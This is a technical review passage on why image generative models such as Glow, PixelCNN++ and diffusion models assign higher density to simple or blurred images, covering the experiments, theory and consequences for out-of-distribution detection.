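Lu and colleagues tested whether drastically changing the training data would change the ranking. They trained Glow, iGPT and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and used each to find the 10 per cent of training images with the lowest density, which are the most cluttered. They then trained new networks on those 5,000 images alone. In the extreme version, they trained on only the one image with the lowest density, which was the same for all three models. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each new network's ranking of the test images and that of the original network of the same type. The paired values come from two points far apart in training.

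| Network | Untrained | Trained on the 5,000 least dense images | Trained on the least dense image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 0.48 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.89 and 0.84 |
| iGPT | 0.03 | 0.80 and 0.94 | 0.96 and 0.94 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.02 | 0.91 and 0.98 | 0.13 and 0.13 |

The networks trained on 5,000 cluttered images ranked simple pictures highest, although none of those pictures were in the training set. The ranking therefore cannot come from the number of simple images in the training set.

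Those high densities are also, strictly speaking, errors. Suppose we sample photographs from the original distribution and keep only the tenth with the lowest density. The distribution of the kept photographs has ten times the original density below the cut-off and zero density above it. Simple pictures lie above the cut-off, so a correct model of this distribution would give them zero density, but the retrained networks give them the highest.

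But 5,000 images cannot reveal a cut-off of this kind, and a method with no neural network would make the same mistake. A Gaussian fitted to cluttered photographs has larger variances than one fitted to the full collection, but it still gives the highest density to images with small coefficients. The experiment shows that networks extrapolate towards simplicity, but not that they rank ordinary photographs wrongly after training on the full collection.

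Even one cluttered photograph gives a network a lot of information about neighbouring pixels. A 32 by 32 picture holds 625 overlapping patches of 8 by 8 pixels, and in most photographs adjacent pixels tend to be alike. A network that learned only that similarity from its one training image would give smooth pictures higher density. PixelCNN++ instead ranked pictures by their resemblance to the training image, and Lu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted that image's colours and texture. The ranking therefore depends on the architecture when a network is trained on one image, but hardly at all when it is trained on 5,000.

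Before training, iGPT and PixelCNN++ show no trace of the ranking, so their architecture alone does not produce it. Untrained Glow does show some of it, probably because a flow has a Gaussian at its output from the start. If an untrained flow does little more than rescale and mix the pixel values, its density is close to a Gaussian over pixels, under which low-contrast images have the highest density. Lu and colleagues conclude that Glow has a built-in simplicity bias that training strengthens, but they leave open why such different networks arrive at the same ranking after training.

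### What flows compute

Flows allow a closer look, because their density splits into a noise term and a Jacobian term. Kirichenko and colleagues studied flows built from coupling layers, in which one part of the image, $x_a$, passes through unchanged and helps to transform the rest, $x_b$:

$$y_b = \left(x_b + t(x_a)\right) e^{s(x_a)}$$

A small network inside the layer computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$. The layer adds the sum of the values of $s$ to the Jacobian term, so training pushes $s$ upwards. A large $s$ also magnifies $y_b$, which lowers the noise term unless $x_b + t(x_a)$ is already close to zero. Training therefore favours a large $s$ only where $-t(x_a)$ accurately predicts the missing pixels.

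If the prediction errors have standard deviation $e$, the best scale is $s = -\ln e$, which gives outputs with a standard deviation of 1. Making the predictions ten times more accurate adds 2.3 nats to the log-density per predicted value. The scale is therefore large in clear sky, where pixels are easy to predict, and small in gravel.

#### Local prediction

In many flows, $x_a$ and $x_b$ alternate like the squares of a chessboard, so every missing pixel has known neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues trained such a flow on greyscale pictures of clothing, then tested it on handwritten digits. Its layers still predicted the missing pixels of the digits well.

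Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the chessboard split with a split into top and bottom halves, so that each layer had to predict one half of the picture from the other. The first layer predicted poorly, but the next two were almost perfect, even on digits. A network trained on clothing could not guess the top of a digit from its lower half alone. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer could use it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this coupling-layer co-adaptation. It works for any picture with enough regularity, whatever the picture shows.

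In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues measured how much of an image's density local regularities explain. They took the difference between each pixel and the average of the surrounding 3 by 3 block, counted how often each size of difference occurs in a collection of images, and scored an image by adding up the log-frequencies of its differences. This score uses no neural network, yet its correlation with Glow's density was above 0.83. The density from a small Glow trained only on 8 by 8 patches had a correlation above 0.95 with that of the full Glow.

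They also combined the wave strengths of one photograph with the wave positions of another. The combined image looks like the photograph that supplied the positions. However, its density under Glow correlated above 0.8 with the density of the photograph that supplied the strengths, and below 0.05 with the density of the one that supplied the positions. This fits the Gaussian formula, which uses only the strengths.

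Glow networks trained separately on CIFAR-10, SVHN and two other collections of small colour photographs ranked images almost identically, with correlations above 0.96 for every pair. The rankings would have differed more if each density were specific to its training collection. Schirrmeister and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks learn the local statistics that all natural images share, and that these statistics dominate the density. In their explanation, the ranking comes from both the data and the network, because the statistics are real properties of photographs and the convolutional design directs the network towards them.

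#### The Jacobian term

Lu and colleagues split Glow's log-density for CIFAR-10 test images into a noise term and a Jacobian term. The Jacobian term alone ranks the images almost exactly as the full log-density does, with a Spearman correlation of 0.9975, compared with 0.588 for the noise term.

They explain this by noting that samples of a high-dimensional Gaussian have similar log-densities, so the noise term hardly varies among images that the flow maps correctly. The wide variation in log-density among photographs must then come from the other term. The correlation is therefore nearly guaranteed for any flow of this kind that fits its data well, and it can't be used to determine whether the ranking comes from the data or from the network.

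The ranking does not require a varying Jacobian term, because the ranking also appears in PixelCNN++ and in the two flows of Osada and colleagues whose Jacobian term is the same for every image.

#### Simple images in dense regions

Osada and colleagues argue that the noise distribution itself attracts simple images. Their inequality relates an image's compressed size $C(x)$, in bits per dimension, to the probability $P$ of a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around its position in noise space:

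$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{L^2}\,(1 - P) \;\leq\; C_1\, e^{C(x)}$$

Here $L$ limits how strongly the flow can stretch distances near the image, and $C_1$ is a constant. For a simple image, the right side is small, so either $P$ or $L$ must be large. A large $P$ means the image lies in a dense part of the noise space, and a large $L$ permits a large Jacobian term.

The first of these conclusions does not follow in high dimensions. Typical noise samples lie about 55 units from the origin, and a ball of radius one contains almost no probability even when centred at the origin. The factor $1 - P$ is then practically 1 for every image, so the inequality cannot force simple images into dense regions, although measurements show that they do lie there.

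In *Multimodal base distributions in conditional flow matching generative models*, Josias and Brink trained flows to follow prescribed paths between noise and images, a method called flow matching, which does not maximize likelihood. They also replaced the single Gaussian with a mixture that had one centre for each class of image. A model trained on CIFAR-10 still gave SVHN a higher density than CIFAR-10 (2.32 against 3.42 bits per dimension), and the mixture gave almost the same figures. The ranking therefore does not require maximum-likelihood training or a single-peaked noise distribution. These flows use a U-Net instead of coupling layers, so the ranking does not require co-adaptation between such layers either.

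#### Changing the architecture

If the architecture imposes the ranking, a different architecture should alter it. Kirichenko and colleagues narrowed the networks inside the coupling layers so that they could not copy neighbouring pixels. With a channel of 50 numbers or fewer, a flow trained on clothing gave clothing much higher densities than digits, which reversed the usual order. The change helped less for a flow trained on celebrity portraits, which still gave SVHN digits slightly higher densities.

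Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutions with fully connected layers, which have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. After training on clothing pictures, this network gave a random clothing picture a higher density than a random digit picture 81 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the convolutional version.

It also fitted the clothing pictures much less well, at 4.8 bits per dimension against 2.9, or about 1,500 extra bits per picture. By the usual standard it is the worse estimate of the density, so its ranking is weak evidence about the true ranking. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* calls controlled comparisons of architectures delicate, and this example shows why, since a new architecture changes the bias and the quality of the fit at the same time.

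On colour photographs, the fully connected Glow behaved much more like the others. Trained on CIFAR-10, it had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.90 with convolutional Glows trained on three different collections. Most of the ranking of colour images therefore does not depend on convolution, which supports the view that the order comes largely from the data. The test is incomplete because both kinds of network are flows with a Gaussian at the output.

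### The case for estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that models are wrong about images from outside their training distribution. They reason that the true CIFAR-10 distribution of animals and vehicles would never produce a house number, so a house number's true density is zero and any positive density a model gives it is a mistake.

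Training can fail to correct the mistake because it involves so little probability. In one example, the true distribution gives equal probability to each of a million pictures, and the model moves 1 per cent of the total to 10,000 other pictures that should have none. Each false picture now has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each genuine picture, but the average negative log-likelihood of the genuine pictures rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8256 nats. If the model moves 0.01 per cent to 100 false pictures instead, they still rank above the genuine ones, and the average rises only to 13.8156.

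The flows of Josias and Brink scored SVHN house-number images at 2.11 bits per dimension when trained on SVHN and 2.32 when trained on CIFAR-10, a gap of about 645 bits per image. If the CIFAR-10 flow's density on these images is a constant fraction of the SVHN flow's, the CIFAR-10 flow gives all house-number images together a probability of roughly $10^{-190}$. Yet under that flow, the average house number has about $10^{1,000}$ times the density of the average CIFAR-10 test image. Removing that probability would improve the fit to CIFAR-10 too little for any experiment to detect.

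Consistent with this, models can learn to avoid the mistake. Kirichenko and colleagues successfully trained flows to give one collection of images high density and another low density. Zhang and colleagues did the same with PixelCNN++ and found that lowering the density of unfamiliar images did not worsen the scores of familiar ones. The architecture therefore permits other, equally good solutions that ordinary training does not find. Zhang and colleagues blame the combination of the architecture with maximum likelihood, which penalizes a model severely for giving a real image no probability but hardly at all for spreading probability a little too widely. The flow-matching result weakens the case for blaming maximum likelihood.

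The argument depends on the claim that the two distributions do not overlap, which Zhang and colleagues call reasonable but untestable. A CIFAR-10 lorry might have a number painted on its side, and we cannot tell from the 50,000 training images whether a tight crop of that number belongs to the distribution. If such crops do occur, even rarely, their true density could be high, because so few of their details can vary.

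Estimation error of this kind also gives no reason to doubt the order of CIFAR-10's own test images. They all belong to the distribution, so the limit on overstated densities applies to them.

Blurred portraits fall between these cases. A diffusion model computes a density by adding up contributions from every noise level. When the noise is strong enough to hide the detail that blurring removes, a noisy blurred portrait looks like a noisy sharp one, so the training data determine the network's output. At lower noise levels, the blurred portrait as a whole is unlike anything in training, though its patches resemble the smooth regions of ordinary portraits. The network must then extrapolate, and Guth and colleagues warn that their training objective does not control the learned density outside the data. The increase in density measured for heavily blurred portraits may therefore be partly an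 error, even if the ranking of unaltered portraits is sound.

### Spectral bias

Neural networks tend to fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, a tendency known as spectral bias. Frequency here describes how fast the network's output changes as its input changes, not how fast brightness changes across an image. Lu and colleagues distinguish spectral bias from the density ranking, though readers can mistake the bias for the ranking's cause because its name suggests a preference for smooth images. Work on diffusion models illustrates the difference.

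Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias*, solved the training of a linear denoiser exactly. Such a network learns each wave of the images separately. At noise level $\sigma$, its error for a wave of variance $\lambda$ shrinks with training time $\tau$ as

$$e^{-2\eta(\sigma^2+\lambda)\tau}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Strong waves converge first. For the images that the network generates, the time a wave needs to reach its correct variance is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$. In the example with two frequency bands, with variances of 1 and 0.01, the fine detail would take about a hundred times as long as the coarse structure. Wang and Pehlevan suggest that stopping too early may explain the malformed fingers and letters in some generated pictures.

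Spectral bias affects the order in which a network learns, and its effect disappears when training is complete, but the density ranking remains. Suppose that partway through training a Gaussian model assigns a fine wave the variance $v'$ when the true variance is $v$. Removing that wave from a typical photograph raises the log-density by $v/(2v')$ nats on average. This gain is positive for any $v'$, so spectral bias can change its size during training but not its sign. If the fine waves start out too strong, the gain even grows as the network learns them. At the end of training, when $v' = v$, the gain is half a nat, so a perfectly trained Gaussian model still ranks blurred images above sharp ones.

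Urfin and colleagues extend the analysis to memorization. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that the time a diffusion network needs to learn the broad features of its data stays about the same as the training set grows, while the time it needs to memorize individual images increases in proportion to the size of the set. They found the same separation in experiments with U-Nets trained on portraits. This helps explain why networks trained on 100,000 images can agree with each other. Their training ends long before they start to reproduce their separate halves of the data. The analysis does not show which images have the highest density in the distribution the networks have learned by then.

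Convolutional networks are another reason to treat the two effects separately. Wang and Pehlevan found the predicted order of learning in U-Nets built from fully connected layers, but in convolutional U-Nets many waves emerged rapidly and at almost the same time. Guth and colleagues' network is a convolutional U-Net, and it still ranks photographs in the usual order.

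## Why the models still generate sharp images

A diffusion model trained on portraits gives a blurred portrait a higher density than a sharp one, but the portraits it generates are sharp. The model generates a picture by sampling at random, and the chance of getting a certain kind of picture is its probability mass, or density times volume. There are so many more possible sharp portraits than blurry ones that the sharp ones have nearly all the mass, despite their lower density.

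### Density times volume in a Gaussian

For example, a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, has a density proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$ at distance $r$ from the centre, so its density is highest at the centre. The squared distance of a random sample is the sum of 3,072 squared standard normal draws. Each square averages 1, so the sum is close to 3,072 and the distance is close to 55.4. The centre's log-density is therefore higher than a typical sample's by about 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats, a density ratio of about $10^{667}$.

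Samples still never land near the centre. For any fraction $s$ below 1, a standard bound on sums of squares (the Chernoff bound) limits the chance of landing within $s$ times the typical distance:

$$P\!\left(r \le s\sqrt{D}\right) \;\le\; \left(s^2 e^{1-s^2}\right)^{D/2}$$

With $D = 3072$ and $s = 1/2$, the chance is below $e^{-977}$, or about one in $10^{424}$.

Volume explains this. A thin shell whose thickness is a fixed fraction of its radius $r$ has a volume proportional to $r^{3072}$, so halving the radius divides the volume by $2^{3072}$. The table compares, in nats, such shells with the one at the typical distance.

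| Distance from centre, relative to typical | Change in log-density | Change in log-volume | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1,152 | −2,129 | −977 |
| 0.9 | +292 | −324 | −32 |
| 1.1 | −323 | +293 | −30 |

Nearly all samples therefore lie in a narrow shell, with distances that vary by only about 0.7 around 55.4.

The same calculation applies to blur. In the earlier example with two frequency bands, the 1,536 fine waves have a variance of 0.01 each. Halving the strength of every fine wave in a typical image raises its log-density by 576 nats. But the chance that a random sample's fine waves have half the usual combined strength or less is below $e^{-488}$. A model can therefore give the blurred version a much higher density and still practically never generate an image like it.

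The same is true when pixel values are whole numbers. The CIFAR-10 model described earlier gives a thousandth of its probability to flat-colour pictures. Each of these pictures is vastly more probable than any one photograph, but only about one sample in a thousand is flat.

### Ordinary photographs vary widely in density

In the Gaussian, nearly all samples have nearly the same log-density, within a few multiples of 39 nats. Information theorists use this to define a typical set, the images whose log-density is close to the average:

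$$\left|\log p(x) - \mathbb{E}[\log p]\right| \le \epsilon$$

For a Gaussian, a small margin $\epsilon$ per dimension includes almost every sample. Guth and colleagues note that the same is true of any model that builds an image from many independent parts.

Density varied by a factor of about $10^{14,000}$ across the 50,000 test photographs. As a rough check on how much volume offsets this, the photographs can be sorted into bands of similar density. The fullest band can hold at most 50,000 times as many photographs as a band with only one, so the probability of the bands appears to vary by a factor of less than $10^5$. Because a band's probability is roughly its density times its volume, volume must offset density to within about five of the 14,000 orders of magnitude.

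The Gumbel distribution that fits the photographs' log-densities has the formula

$$P(\log p(x) \le \ell) = \exp\!\left(-e^{-(\ell-\mu)/\beta}\right)$$

where $\mu$ sets the position and $\beta$ the spread. The probability falls off extremely fast far below $\mu$ but only exponentially above it. Independent parts would instead give a symmetric bell curve.

Guth and colleagues mention one simple distribution that does produce a Gumbel. Pick a random direction in the space of images, then pick a distance $r$ from the centre that is exponentially distributed, so that short distances are the most common. The probability at distance $r$ spreads over a sphere whose area is proportional to $r^{d-1}$, so the log-density is approximately

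$$\log p(x) \approx -(d-1)\ln r + \text{constant}$$

The negative logarithm of an exponentially distributed number has a Gumbel distribution. Under that distribution, the middle 80 per cent of samples would span 13.4 decibels per dimension, compared with about 10 for the photographs. With 4,096 dimensions, halving the distance multiplies the density by about $10^{1,233}$, although samples at both distances are common.

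This distribution is only an illustration. It treats all directions alike, so its samples would look like random noise of varying contrast. But it shows how a model's samples can span a huge range of densities without concentrating at any one level. Guth and colleagues do not explain why real photographs follow the same curve.

The Gumbel result complicates the thin-shell picture. High density alone does not make an image atypical, since a photograph of a small object on a white background has one of the highest densities and is also ordinary. Heavily blurred portraits do not appear in the samples because they occupy a tiny volume, which their density indicates only roughly.

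### Searching for the densest images

Karczewski and colleagues produced their cartoons and blurry pictures with a high-density sampler, which changes one part of the ordinary procedure for generating images.

On a diffusion model's random path from noise to image, each small step moves the image along the score, towards higher density, and then adds a little fresh noise. On its deterministic path, each step moves the image only half as far along the score and adds no noise. Both paths produce images with the correct frequencies. The high-density sampler combines the full-strength movement of the random path with the absence of noise:

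1. It draws pure noise, as usual.
2. It removes noise along either ordinary path until it reaches a chosen intermediate noise level $t$, which leaves a partly noisy picture.
3. From there to zero noise, it follows the full-strength movement without adding any noise back.

In symbols, the last step solves

$$\frac{dy_s}{ds} = f(s)\,y_s - g^2(s)\,\nabla \log p_s(y_s)$$

where $s$ runs down from $t$ to 0, $f$ describes how the model rescales the image, $g$ how quickly noise enters in the forward direction, and $\nabla \log p_s$ is the score.

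The aim is to find the highest-density image that could have produced the partly noisy picture. Karczewski and colleagues derived an exact equation for this, but each step would take at least 6,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one for CIFAR-10 pictures and roughly 400,000 times as much for 256 by 256 images. The smooth path the equation describes is also not guaranteed to exist. If the data were Gaussian, the terms that require the extra computation would vanish, leaving the simple rule above. For photographs the rule is an approximation, but on CIFAR-10 its result had higher density than all 512 ordinary completions of the same noisy picture, at every noise level tested.

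#### Blur, cartoons and blank images

Starting the full-strength movement at a low noise level gives blurry images, starting at a moderate level gives cartoons, and starting at a high level gives blank images.

A Gaussian model accounts for two of these. Let a wave have variance $v$ in the data and let the noise at the starting point have variance $t$. Ordinary sampling gives the wave its correct strength. Solving the equation shows that the high-density sampler multiplies that strength by

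$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{v+t}}$$

In the two-band example, noise of variance 0.1 leaves the coarse waves with 95 per cent of their strength and the fine waves with 30 per cent, so the result is blurry. When the noise is much stronger than every wave, the result is close to the average image, which is blank.

The Gaussian model can't produce cartoons because it weakens the fine waves that a crisp outline needs. Local dimension explains cartoons better, as described earlier. *Understanding Likelihood in Diffusion Models* proposes, only as a hypothesis, that diffusion models learn images in a branching tree with the simplest forms at the root.

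The table gives average densities in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a higher density. The last column uses the starting noise level that gave the highest density.

| Model | Ordinary samples | High-density samples |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.17 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 | 3.16 | −2.74 |
| FFHQ portraits | 1.01 | −4.01 |
| Churches, 256 by 256 | 0.77 | −1.15 |

The CIFAR-10 difference of 3.93 bits per dimension means that an average high-density picture has about $10^{3,600}$ times the density of an ordinary one. For the portraits, the factor is about $10^{297,000}$. The CIFAR-10 difference is eight times the standard deviation of ordinary samples, so ordinary sampling has practically no chance of producing such pictures.

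As with heavily blurred portraits, part of the gap may be estimation error, because these pictures are unlike the training data.

### Using density to control detail

The high-density sampler raises density so much that its pictures no longer look real. Smaller changes in density alter the amount of detail while keeping pictures realistic, and *Devil is in the Details* studies two ways to make these changes.

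#### Prior guidance

The simplest method is to multiply the starting noise by a number slightly below 1 and then follow the deterministic path as usual. Earlier researchers noticed that this reduces detail but keeps the subject of the picture. A multiplier above 1 adds detail.

Scaling the noise down moves it towards the centre of the Gaussian, so the starting point becomes denser. The finished image becomes denser too if a condition called score alignment holds:

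$$\nabla \log p_0(x_0)^{\mathsf T}\;\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_T}\;\nabla \log p_T(x_T) \;\ge\; 0$$

Here $x_T$ is the starting noise, $x_0$ is the finished image, and the middle matrix describes how the image responds to small changes in the noise. The last two factors together give the direction in which the image moves when the noise shifts towards higher density. The condition requires this direction to be at most 90 degrees from the direction in which the image's density rises fastest.

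Score alignment always holds when the path from noise to image is linear, but the paper gives a counterexample showing that it can fail when the path is not. In a test on randomly drawn starting points, it held for 97 per cent of them with a CIFAR-10 model and for all of them with EDM2, the latent diffusion model trained on ImageNet.

With a Gaussian model, multiplying the noise by 0.9 would multiply every wave in the picture by 0.9 and raise the log-density by 292 nats. This only lowers the contrast, so the loss of texture in real generators must come from the nonlinear part of the network. Ordinary sampling would draw noise that close to the centre of its distribution with a probability below $e^{-31}$. Prior guidance can therefore produce pictures that the model would almost never generate by ordinary sampling, but it can't target a particular density.

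#### Density guidance

Density guidance sets the density directly. Suppose the ordinary path has velocity $u_t$ and the new path has velocity $\tilde u_t$. Along the new path, the log-density changes at the rate

$$\frac{d \log p_t(x_t)}{dt} = -\operatorname{div} u_t(x_t) + \nabla \log p_t(x_t)^{\mathsf T}\left(\tilde u_t(x_t) - u_t(x_t)\right)$$

Many velocities give the same rate. The method chooses the one closest to the original, which differs from it only along the score.

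The next step is to choose a rate that keeps the picture realistic. One option is to generate many pictures, record their densities at each noise level, and hold the new picture at a fixed rank among them. But typical densities differ between subjects. In EDM2, for instance, pictures of foxes and whistles have clearly different distributions of density, and it would be impractical to measure a separate distribution for every possible text prompt. *Devil is in the Details* avoids the measurement with an approximation that holds in high dimensions. The sampler then follows the ordinary deterministic path, except that it multiplies the score by

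$$\eta_t(x) = 1 + \frac{\sqrt{2D}\;\Phi^{-1}(q)}{\left\|\sigma_t \nabla \log p_t(x)\right\|^2}$$

The user chooses $q$, a number between 0 and 1. $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the value below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability $q$, and $\sigma_t$ is the noise level. When $q = 0.5$, the factor is 1 and the path is the ordinary one. Increasing $q$ gives smoother, less detailed images with higher density.

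For a picture with 3,072 values and $q = 0.99$, the numerator is about 182. While the noise is strong, the denominator is close to 3,072, so the factor is about 1.06, and increasing the score by 6 per cent is enough to aim for the densest 1 per cent of pictures. The high-density sampler follows the same path with a factor of 2, which explains why its results are so extreme.

The denominator shrinks as the noise weakens, so the factor depends on both the noise level and the image. Other researchers had scaled the score up by a fixed amount and obtained oversimplified images. The experiments stop the guidance when the noise falls to about 0.6 of the signal's scale, the level at which density correlates most closely with the PNG size of the finished image. The procedure adds no computation, because the sampler already computes the score at every step.

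Another version adds random noise without affecting the density, by removing the part of the noise that points along the score and applying a small correction. Noise added early changes the composition, and noise added late changes only small details. Density guidance and prior guidance produce results that look much alike, which suggests that both control the same property of the image.

### Ranking photographs by powered density

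Most generators that accept a label or text prompt push the picture further towards the prompt than the model's own probabilities would. The usual technique, classifier-free guidance, takes the motion that the model predicts with the prompt, subtracts part of the motion it predicts without one, and amplifies the difference. Researchers usually motivate it with a powered density:

$$p_\omega(x \mid y) \;\propto\; p(x \mid y)^{\omega}\, p(x)^{1-\omega}$$

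Here $y$ is the label, $p(x \mid y)$ is the density of image $x$ given the label, $p(x)$ is its density without the label, and $\omega$ is the power. When $\omega = 1$, the formula reduces to $p(x \mid y)$.

In *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026), Falkiewicz, Lavda and colleagues ranked real ImageNet photographs by this formula within each of the 1,000 categories, computing the densities in the latent space of a pretrained generator. They used CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text, to measure whether each photograph fitted a description of a complex picture better than a description of a simple one. They compared the top tenth of each category with the bottom tenth.

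At a power of 1, the top photographs tended strongly to be simple, in line with the other measurements. As the power rose, they became more complex on average, until almost no preference for either simplicity or complexity remained. Categories varied widely, and in some the trend went the other way or reversed partway. In the hammerhead shark category, the top photographs had simple compositions at low powers, while those at high powers had more complex scenes and showed more of the animal's characteristic features.

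The logarithm of the formula explains the change:

$$\log p_\omega(x \mid y) = \log p(x \mid y) + (\omega - 1)\left[\log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x)\right] + \text{constant}$$

A plain background raises both densities in the bracket by nearly the same amount, so most of its effect cancels. By Bayes' rule, the bracket equals $\log p(y \mid x)$ minus a constant, so it measures how clearly the picture belongs to the category. Suppose the log-density given the label "shark" is 600 nats higher for a simple photograph than for a detailed one, but adding the label raised the simple photograph's log-density by only 10 nats and the detailed one's by 40. The detailed photograph ranks higher once $(\omega-1) \times 30$ exceeds 600, which means a power $\omega$ above 21.

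At high powers, the ranking depends on small differences between large estimated numbers, and the formula multiplies any error in them by $\omega - 1$. When Falkiewicz and colleagues trained their generator with less precise density calculations, the results diverged substantially at powers of 32 and above. The ranking also does not directly describe the images that guided generators produce, because classifier-free guidance does not in general sample from the powered density.

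### Density depends on the coordinates

Unlike a density alone, the bracket in that formula also stays the same when the same images are described with different numbers. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) starts from the change-of-variables formula that flows use. If an invertible function gives each image new coordinates, the density falls where the function spreads images apart and rises where it squeezes them together, but the probability of any set of images does not change. A ratio of two densities at the same image does not change either, because both densities change by the same factor.

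Le Lan and Dinh prove that the new densities can be almost anything. Take a density $p$ that is positive everywhere on a convex space, and any continuous positive score $s$ that stays above some minimum. There is an invertible function that gives every image $x$ the density $s(x)$. It changes only one of the $D$ coordinates, replacing the last one with

$$\int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_1, \dots, x_{D-1}, t)}{s(x_1, \dots, x_{D-1}, t)}\,dt$$

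Where the original density is twice the target, the function doubles the spacing between neighbouring images, which halves the density. A suitable choice of $s$ would give sharp photographs the highest density.

Fixing the overall distribution in advance does not remove the problem. For any two points in a space of two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct an invertible function that swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The function first changes coordinates to make the distribution uniform. It then rotates a small region around the midpoint of the two points, turning the inside by half a circle and the edge not at all, and reverses the change of coordinates. Such a function can swap the centre of a Gaussian with a typical sample.

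Those functions are artificial, but everyday choices have similar effects. Image files usually store brightness on a curved scale, on which the physical amount of light is roughly the stored value raised to the power 2.2. Converting a model's density to physical light changes the log-density by

$$-\sum_i \left(\ln 2.2 + 1.2 \ln x_i\right)$$

where the stored values $x_i$ run from 0 to 1. A uniform picture with value 0.1 then gains about 2.6 nats per value, or 3.8 bits per dimension, over one with value 0.9. That is almost as large as the gap between ordinary and high-density CIFAR-10 samples. Guth and colleagues found that brightness hardly affects density, but this would no longer be true if the same images were measured in physical light.

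The preference for blurred images does not change under a linear change of coordinates, such as rewriting the image as waves or wavelets, because this multiplies every density by the same factor. Only a function that stretches some images more than others can reorder them. A flow's mapping from images to noise is such a function. The log-density in the noise coordinates is only one of the two terms in the image's log-density, and in Glow that term ranks CIFAR-10 images rather differently from the full log-density.

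The density a model assigns to an image depends on the coordinates used to describe it, but the probability of generating a sharp image is the same in every coordinate system. A model can therefore give blurry images higher density and still generate sharp ones.

### Why likelihood training works on fine detail

Training for likelihood raises the average log-density of sharp photographs, and most of the bits in a sharp photograph describe fine detail. Suppose the power in a 32 by 32 greyscale picture falls with the square of spatial frequency. The finest wave along one axis then has 1/16 the amplitude of the coarsest, so recording it to the same precision takes only four fewer bits. But about three quarters of the waves are in the finer bands, and if the finest waves take three bits each, those bands account for about two thirds of the total bits.

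Fine detail takes many bits to encode, so detailed images have low density. For the same reason, a model that predicts detail slightly better saves many bits on every photograph, which is why detail dominates training. Confusing these two effects may have led to the mistaken belief that likelihood favours sharp images. Even under a model that describes fine detail accurately, images with less detail usually have higher density.

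The training loss of a diffusion model is a sum over noise levels, and researchers can choose how to weight them. *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) explains that weights chosen for likelihood heavily emphasize the lowest noise levels, where the network must predict tiny pixel differences. Weights chosen for visual quality emphasize higher noise levels, which determine the overall structure of the picture. Models trained for likelihood therefore often generate less realistic images.

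Esfandiari and colleagues combined two existing networks without retraining either. They used EDM, trained for visual quality, at high noise levels and VDM, trained for likelihood, at low ones. On CIFAR-10, EDM alone needed 3.21 bits per dimension. Using VDM for only the last 4 per cent of the noise schedule reduced this to 3.09, or about 370 fewer bits per image.

If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual, the noise in that last stretch is about a quarter of a grey level or less. EDM was not trained on noise this weak, so VDM filled a gap as well as replacing a weaker network. The difference is invisible to viewers but has a large effect on likelihood. Esfandiari and colleagues also cite findings that models trained on images with only 32 brightness levels per colour, instead of 256, can generate better-looking pictures.

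Likelihood training also penalizes models that generate blurry images. Suppose a Gaussian model gives a fine wave the variance $v'$ when its true variance is $v$. The average cost in nats, compared with the correct model, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{v}{v'} - 1 - \ln\frac{v}{v'}\right)$$

If a model generates fine waves at a tenth of their true strength, then $v/v' = 100$ and its training loss rises by about 47 nats for each such wave, compared with only about 1.8 nats if it generates them ten times too strong. Training on sharp photographs therefore strongly penalizes generating blur, even though the trained model gives a blurred copy of any typical photograph a higher density than the original.

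## How the ranking breaks out-of-distribution detection

A classifier trained on animals and vehicles will assign a photograph of a house number to one of its own categories, possibly with high confidence. One proposed safeguard is to train a density model on the same pictures and refuse to classify any input with low density. According to *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, the idea goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. The safeguard relies on unfamiliar images having low density, but simple images have high density, so it lets through unfamiliar images that are simple enough.

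### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* tested the flow model Glow on pairs of datasets with the same image format. The table gives average bits per dimension on test images, where a lower number means a higher density.

| Flow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
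| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

The flow trained on CIFAR-10 encodes SVHN's house-number images in 1.075 fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10's own test images. That is about 3,300 bits per image, or a density ratio of roughly $10^{994}$. The whole distribution of SVHN scores is shifted towards higher density, so outliers do not explain the gap. The gap was also present throughout training.

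Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, gave SVHN a higher density than the portraits. The ImageNet model described earlier also gave a higher density to CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories, than to ImageNet. Autoregressive models and variational autoencoders also failed on the clothing and CIFAR-10 pairs. A model trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10 does not fail this way.

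Detection studies usually summarize performance with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random unfamiliar image a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Kamkari and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.063 when they used low density to detect SVHN images with a flow trained on CIFAR-10, so the detector picked the wrong image about 94 per cent of the time. With the datasets swapped, the AUROC was 0.987.

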